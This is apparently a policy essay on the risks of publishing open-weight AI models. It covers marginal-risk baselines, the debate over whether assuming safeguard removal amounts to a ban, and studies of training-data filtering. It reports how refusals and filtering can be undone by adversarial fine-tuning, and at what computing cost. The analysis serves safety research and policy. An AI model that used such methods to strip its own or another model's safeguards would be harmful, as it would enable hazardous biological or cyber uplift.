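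The baseline had changed again before the end of July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 had replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, so a marginal risk assessment made in June could have been out of date by August.

A short gap reduces the marginal risk of publishing a leading model. Suppose that a new open-weight model would add $100 million of harm a year, but that another developer will publish an equally capable one five months later whatever happens. The first release then adds only the harm of those five months:

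$100 million × 5/12 ≈ $42 million

These figures are invented, and the calculation depends on the second release being certain. If each developer excuses its release by pointing to the next release, none takes responsibility for the continuing harm. Defenders can also use the five months to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models, before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

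### Five small releases

Even accurate marginal risk assessments can miss a large increase in risk if it comes in small steps. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on hazardous biology tasks with its refusals removed, and a rule allows any new release that scores no more than five points above the best model already available. If five developers then publish models in turn, each scoring four points higher than the last, every release complies with the rule, but the best available score rises to 60%.

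| Release | Score without refusals | Above the previous model | Above the original 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 48% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 52% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 56% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 60% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, even though together they raise the score from 40% to 60%. A single release that raised it by the same amount would have failed.

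The increase in harm could be greater than the scores suggest. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires completing a chain of tasks. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that the attacker relies on the model for all of them, and that the model's chance of success at each step equals its score. The chance of completing the attack then rises by a factor of:

(0.60 / 0.40)¹⁰ ≈ 58

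Each release by itself multiplies the chance by 2.0 to 2.6. Real attackers have their own skills and the steps are not independent, so the true factor could be very different. Still, a five-point allowance may permit a much larger increase in risk than it appears to.

One remedy is a fixed baseline. If every release had to stay within five points of the original 40%, only the first would pass. Another is to keep the moving baseline but limit the total increase. With a limit of 12 points, the first three releases would pass and the last two would fail. Someone would have to track the total and decide when, if ever, to reset it. A government that monitored open-weight models as NTIA recommended could do this more easily than a single developer.

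The EU Code partly protects against this problem. Its risk tiers depend on what a model can do, so a tier at 50% would apply to the third release even if the latest step was small. A chain of "similarly safe" models is also hard to build, because a reference model from after July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment. NIST's Practice 1.3 has no comparable check.

### Whether a fixed baseline is unfair to latecomers

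Suppose a developer outside the rule's reach has already published the 60% model. A second developer finishes a model with the same score and wants to publish it. A fixed baseline of 40% would prohibit this. But attackers can already download the first model, so blocking the second may prevent no harm. It would also deprive users of a competing product and leave the first developer with the market to itself.

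This objection is strong if the two models are interchangeable, but equal scores don't establish that. The second model might run on cheaper hardware or improve more when an attacker fine-tunes it on biology data. The UK AI Security Institute paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. A cheaper model with the same score could considerably help an attacker who needs thousands of attempts.

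The objection also applies only after somebody has published the first model at that level. A fixed baseline is most useful before then, when refusing a release can still keep the ability out of circulation. A sensible rule would use a fixed baseline for any model that would exceed the highest level publicly available. It would allow the release of a later model if tests of that model and the one already available, without refusals and after hostile fine-tuning, showed that the later model added no material risk at a similar cost. Developers would still have a reason to wait for a rival in another country to publish first, and no national rule could entirely remove it.

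## Whether assuming removal amounts to a ban on open weights

A developer that assesses an open-weight model without its removable safeguards will sometimes fail a model that would have passed with its refusals intact. Critics fear that every capable model would eventually fail this way, so that a rule about testing would become a ban on publishing weights. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer must judge an open-weight model as if its removable safeguards were absent.
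2. Above some level of ability, the unprotected model's risk exceeds any acceptable limit.
3. No available safeguard survives tampering by someone who has the weights.
4. Nothing else may count in the model's favour.

If all four premises are true, no developer may publish the weights of a model above that level. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

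### The dispute from SB 1047 to 2026

The argument became prominent in 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in Fortune that August that the bill would "shackle open-source development". She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might shut down, but in the version that passed, the duty to shut a model down covered only copies its developer controlled. She also thought that no developer could predict every use of its model. This concern is more serious, because the bill also covered altered copies, but it required developers to take reasonable care, which is much less than predicting every use.

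Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His message didn't mention open weights, so the veto ended the bill without settling whether developers should be held responsible for the removal of safeguards.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open development, objected to advice in NIST's first draft guidance on misuse that developers be able to withdraw a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release. It called this advice "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models". It wanted NIST to assign responsibility for each risk to whoever could best reduce it, and warned that strict guidance would deter responsible developers while less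 responsible ones carried on.

This objection is fair when applied to duties that an open-weight developer can't perform. But the developer can test the model before release, when it still has sole control of the weights and can remove the refusals itself. Assigning the risk to a later party also works poorly when that party is anonymous.

The Trump administration supported open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that they have "geostrategic value" and that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer". It also wanted CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. A developer could assess a model with its safeguards removed without contradicting the plan, but a government that used the result to block a release would depart from it.

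In July 2026, President Xi urged China to encourage open source, while in October UK AISI published evidence that one of the best safeguards for open-weight models may not last.

### A limit on ability and a ban on a category

A ban on open weights would forbid publication whatever a model could do. A limit on ability, applied after removing the refusals, would forbid it only for models that are too dangerous in that state. Two invented models from the earlier examples both scored 4% on hazardous biology tasks as shipped, but one scored 55% without refusals and the other 12%. With a limit of 50%, three possible rules would treat them as follows:

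| Rule | Publish the 12% model | Publish the 55% model | Sell access to the 55% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Limit applied after removal | Allowed | Forbidden unless something else reduces the risk | Allowed if the service's safeguards work |
| Limit applied with refusals intact | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Critics can correctly reply that a low enough limit amounts to a ban. At a limit of 10%, neither developer could publish. But their objection is to where the limit is set, which would be hard to debate without knowing what models score once their refusals are removed.

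The first premise is close to true for severe harms such as biological attacks, but it is too strong for small-scale misuse by casual users, some of whom will use the original model with its refusals intact.

### Whether any open-weight model is above the limit

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b showed that a developer can run a worst-case assessment and still publish the weights, at least for a model of that ability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

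In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel are less reassured by the example. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard they call a "moving target" and say OpenAI applied without external oversight. METR reviewed the method but had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

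The second premise is almost true by definition, since some level of ability would be unacceptable in anyone's hands. The argument therefore depends on whether current open-weight models have reached that level, and there are signs that some may be close. In 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. Both companies kept the weights private and added safeguards outside the model.

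O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Deep Ignorance* that open-weight models trail equivalent closed models by six to twelve months. By that estimate, open-weight models with abilities similar to Opus 4's would have appeared by the summer of 2026. Özcan and colleagues point out that an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was already ahead of Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, and Anthropic had not disclosed the tests behind its judgement that Opus 4 needed strong outer safeguards. A published model may already have passed the level at which Anthropic thought those safeguards necessary, but only a test without refusals could show whether one has.

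### How Deep Ignorance tested data filtering

The third premise is largely correct for safeguards that developers add after the main training run. Casper and colleagues report that the creators of these safeguards often claim they resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but that when other researchers attack them, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Filtering the training data is the main hope for more durable safeguards.

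O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. The strongest filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless, so that stage lost only about 5% of its documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

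O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions to measure what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, far better than guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

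The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper called filtering "a powerful tool in helping developers balance safety and innovation".

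O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" because an attacker who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as the original training, so the filter was still a removable safeguard for anyone who had the right text.

Obtaining that text may be the main obstacle. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect hazardous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. They also note that nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

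Filtering has another weakness, which people can exploit without training the model. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, it could answer questions about the subject. A defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

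How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. A person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so a model that only repeats the paper gives little extra help. But human experts find better papers than novices do, and understand them better. Casper and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether a large model that is ignorant of a field uses a search tool as well as one that knows the field. If the ignorant model does much worse, filtering would keep a good deal of its value even against an attacker who has the relevant documents.

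The study also used modest models. Without filtering, they scored only about 50% on the original WMDP test, and they were not trained as chatbots or agents. The results show that filtering can work on factual knowledge in a small model, but it may not work as well in a leading one. Filtering also seems much less useful against tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without precise knowledge.

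### What happened with protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from UK AISI, Oxford and other institutions reported a similar experiment in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences in roughly the way a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, but somebody could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus.

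The researchers trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins had more effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 at predicting mutations in viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the filtered models improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two groups improved almost equally.

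Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. The table compares the largest models in the two studies.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 6.9 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Original training | 550 billion tokens | About 315 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning in the attack | 305 million tokens (0.06%) | Up to 1.4 billion tokens (0.4%) |
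| Estimated computing cost of one attack | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Getting the missing data | Probably expensive | Mostly public |

Maiwald and colleagues made both cost estimates. For the earlier study, they worked from O'Brien and colleagues' report that four attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and they assumed the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

The computing costs are similar, so the main difference is in the last row. Filtering can delay an attacker who has to write or collect specialised text, but it offers little protection when the missing data is in a public database. Keeping that data private would not fully solve the problem. When the researchers trained a filtered protein model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations.

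The tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and no one has established how such scores relate to the risk of an attack, so these results don't show that the models are dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, because training is expensive. They also found that recovery cost more for larger models, and think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost only about $8,000. But it rose faster than that between some of the smaller models, so the true figure could be much higher.

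UK AISI summarises filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering of biological models slows or deters attackers without stopping them. It adds that general-purpose language models can now help people remove these safeguards, so attackers may need less skill as well as less money. The case also supports Newsom's warning about smaller, specialised models, since a protein model of this size would have been far below SB 1047's threshold.

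### Whether newer methods do better

Other researchers are trying to make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) left medical text out of a model's training and, at intervals during training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. For a model with one billion weights, matching an unfiltered model then took an attacker over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as it did after filtering alone.

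That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. If the same multiple applied to the $50 attack on the Deep Ignorance models, the cost would rise to about $1,000. This is only a rough estimate because the subjects and models differ, but it suggests that computing costs alone won't deter a serious attacker soon. The extra fine-tuning would be a greater deterrent if it also required much more data, because scarce data is harder to buy than computing time.

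Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This preserved more useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and it became more effective as models grew. They caution that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter missed or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

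On present evidence, no safeguard survives an attacker who has the weights, modest funds and the right data. The third premise is therefore true if "survives" refers to that attacker, but too strong if it means that every safeguard is worthless. Filtering might still stop people who can't get the data, as long as no one who can get it is likely to share an altered copy.

### What else can count in a model's favour

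The fourth premise is false, since a developer can point to several things besides safeguards in the weights. One is that publishing a model similar to those already available adds little risk. OpenAI partly relied on this argument for gpt-oss, and the AI Alliance urged NIST to adopt marginal risk as the standard. The argument helps developers who follow others, but does little for the first to publish a model at a new level of ability.

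Staged release is another option. A developer can begin with a small group of testers or a closed service, watch for unexpected misuse, and correct the model while it still can. Casper and colleagues also describe technical methods that fall between open and closed release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, though, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model the developer would have to hold back. Another method keeps the model encrypted while it runs, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

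These stages give the developer better evidence and defenders time to prepare. They don't by themselves make the last stage safer, because once the weights are public, everyone has the same access as if the developer had published them on the first day.

The most developed alternative to a choice between open and closed is a tiered system from the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels. Under the proposal by Özcan and colleagues, openness would depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a set risk threshold but still had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as approved scientists use the UK Biobank's medical data. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

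Verified access would preserve much of the research value of open weights, but every recipient is another possible source of a leak. Suppose that 500 research groups each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year. These figures are invented. The chance of at least one leak is then:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

That is better than guaranteed publication, but a developer would have to include it in its risk assessment, as a closed developer includes theft. For a start-up or hobbyist outside the approved group, this tier would also differ little from a ban. Access controls face a further problem if outsiders can rebuild a restricted model from its published description. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on how well coding agents can do this with biological AI tools and considered what the results mean for access controls.

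Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this may become the safest course, especially if governments and technical experts agree on it. GovAI was stricter in one respect in its earlier advice to NIST, because it recommended against publishing any model more capable than all existing ones. Both proposals restrict models by capability, and neither would withdraw open-weight models already in use.

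Defences in society can also reduce the harm from a published model. Özcan and colleagues suggest tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. If screening stopped half of the attacks that an altered model made possible, it would halve the expected harm from those attacks, whether or not the model still refused anything. A developer can reasonably count defences that are already working in its risk assessment, but it should be much more cautious about counting those that governments have only promised, since it can't withdraw the weights if governments don't deliver.

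### Whether open weights should be exempt

If a removal test would stop some open releases, lawmakers could exempt open-weight models from it. The best objection is that riskier releases would then face less scrutiny, when greater risk usually brings more. If the developer of the 55% model sold access to it, the developer would have to show that its filters, monitoring and refusals stopped customers from getting dangerous help. If it published the same weights under an exemption, it could rely on refusals that anyone can train away. Developers would face the harder test when they could still correct a mistake, and a company with a dangerous model could avoid that test by publishing the weights.

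Özcan and colleagues raise this concern about Europe, where they want the AI Office's evaluators to prevent a "two-tier system" in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and similarly capable open ones face very little. The AI Alliance worries instead that rules will be unduly strict on open models compared with alternatives that pose a similar balance of risks and benefits. Both want similar risks to be treated similarly. A removal test fits that principle because it measures each model under the conditions its misusers will face. It affects open-weight models more because publishing the weights gives misusers more freedom.

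Openness has benefits that a closed service can't match, and these are a legitimate reason to accept more risk. A government that values these benefits highly could set a higher risk limit for open releases and explain why. That would be more honest than keeping the same limit and counting safeguards that misusers will remove.

### How much of the argument holds today

For severe misuse, the first premise holds, and the third holds wherever an attacker can get the missing data. The second holds once a model reaches some level of ability, but nobody has published tests that show which current open-weight models have reached it. The fourth doesn't hold, and without it the argument doesn't lead to a ban.

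The critics are still right that the limit could become very restrictive. If models keep improving while safeguards remain easy to remove and society's defences don't change, more of the leading models would fail a removal test each year. Their developers would have to keep the weights private until the marginal risk fell. In practice, that would be a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models, although developers could still release smaller, weaker ones. Better tamper resistance or stronger defences would delay the ban.
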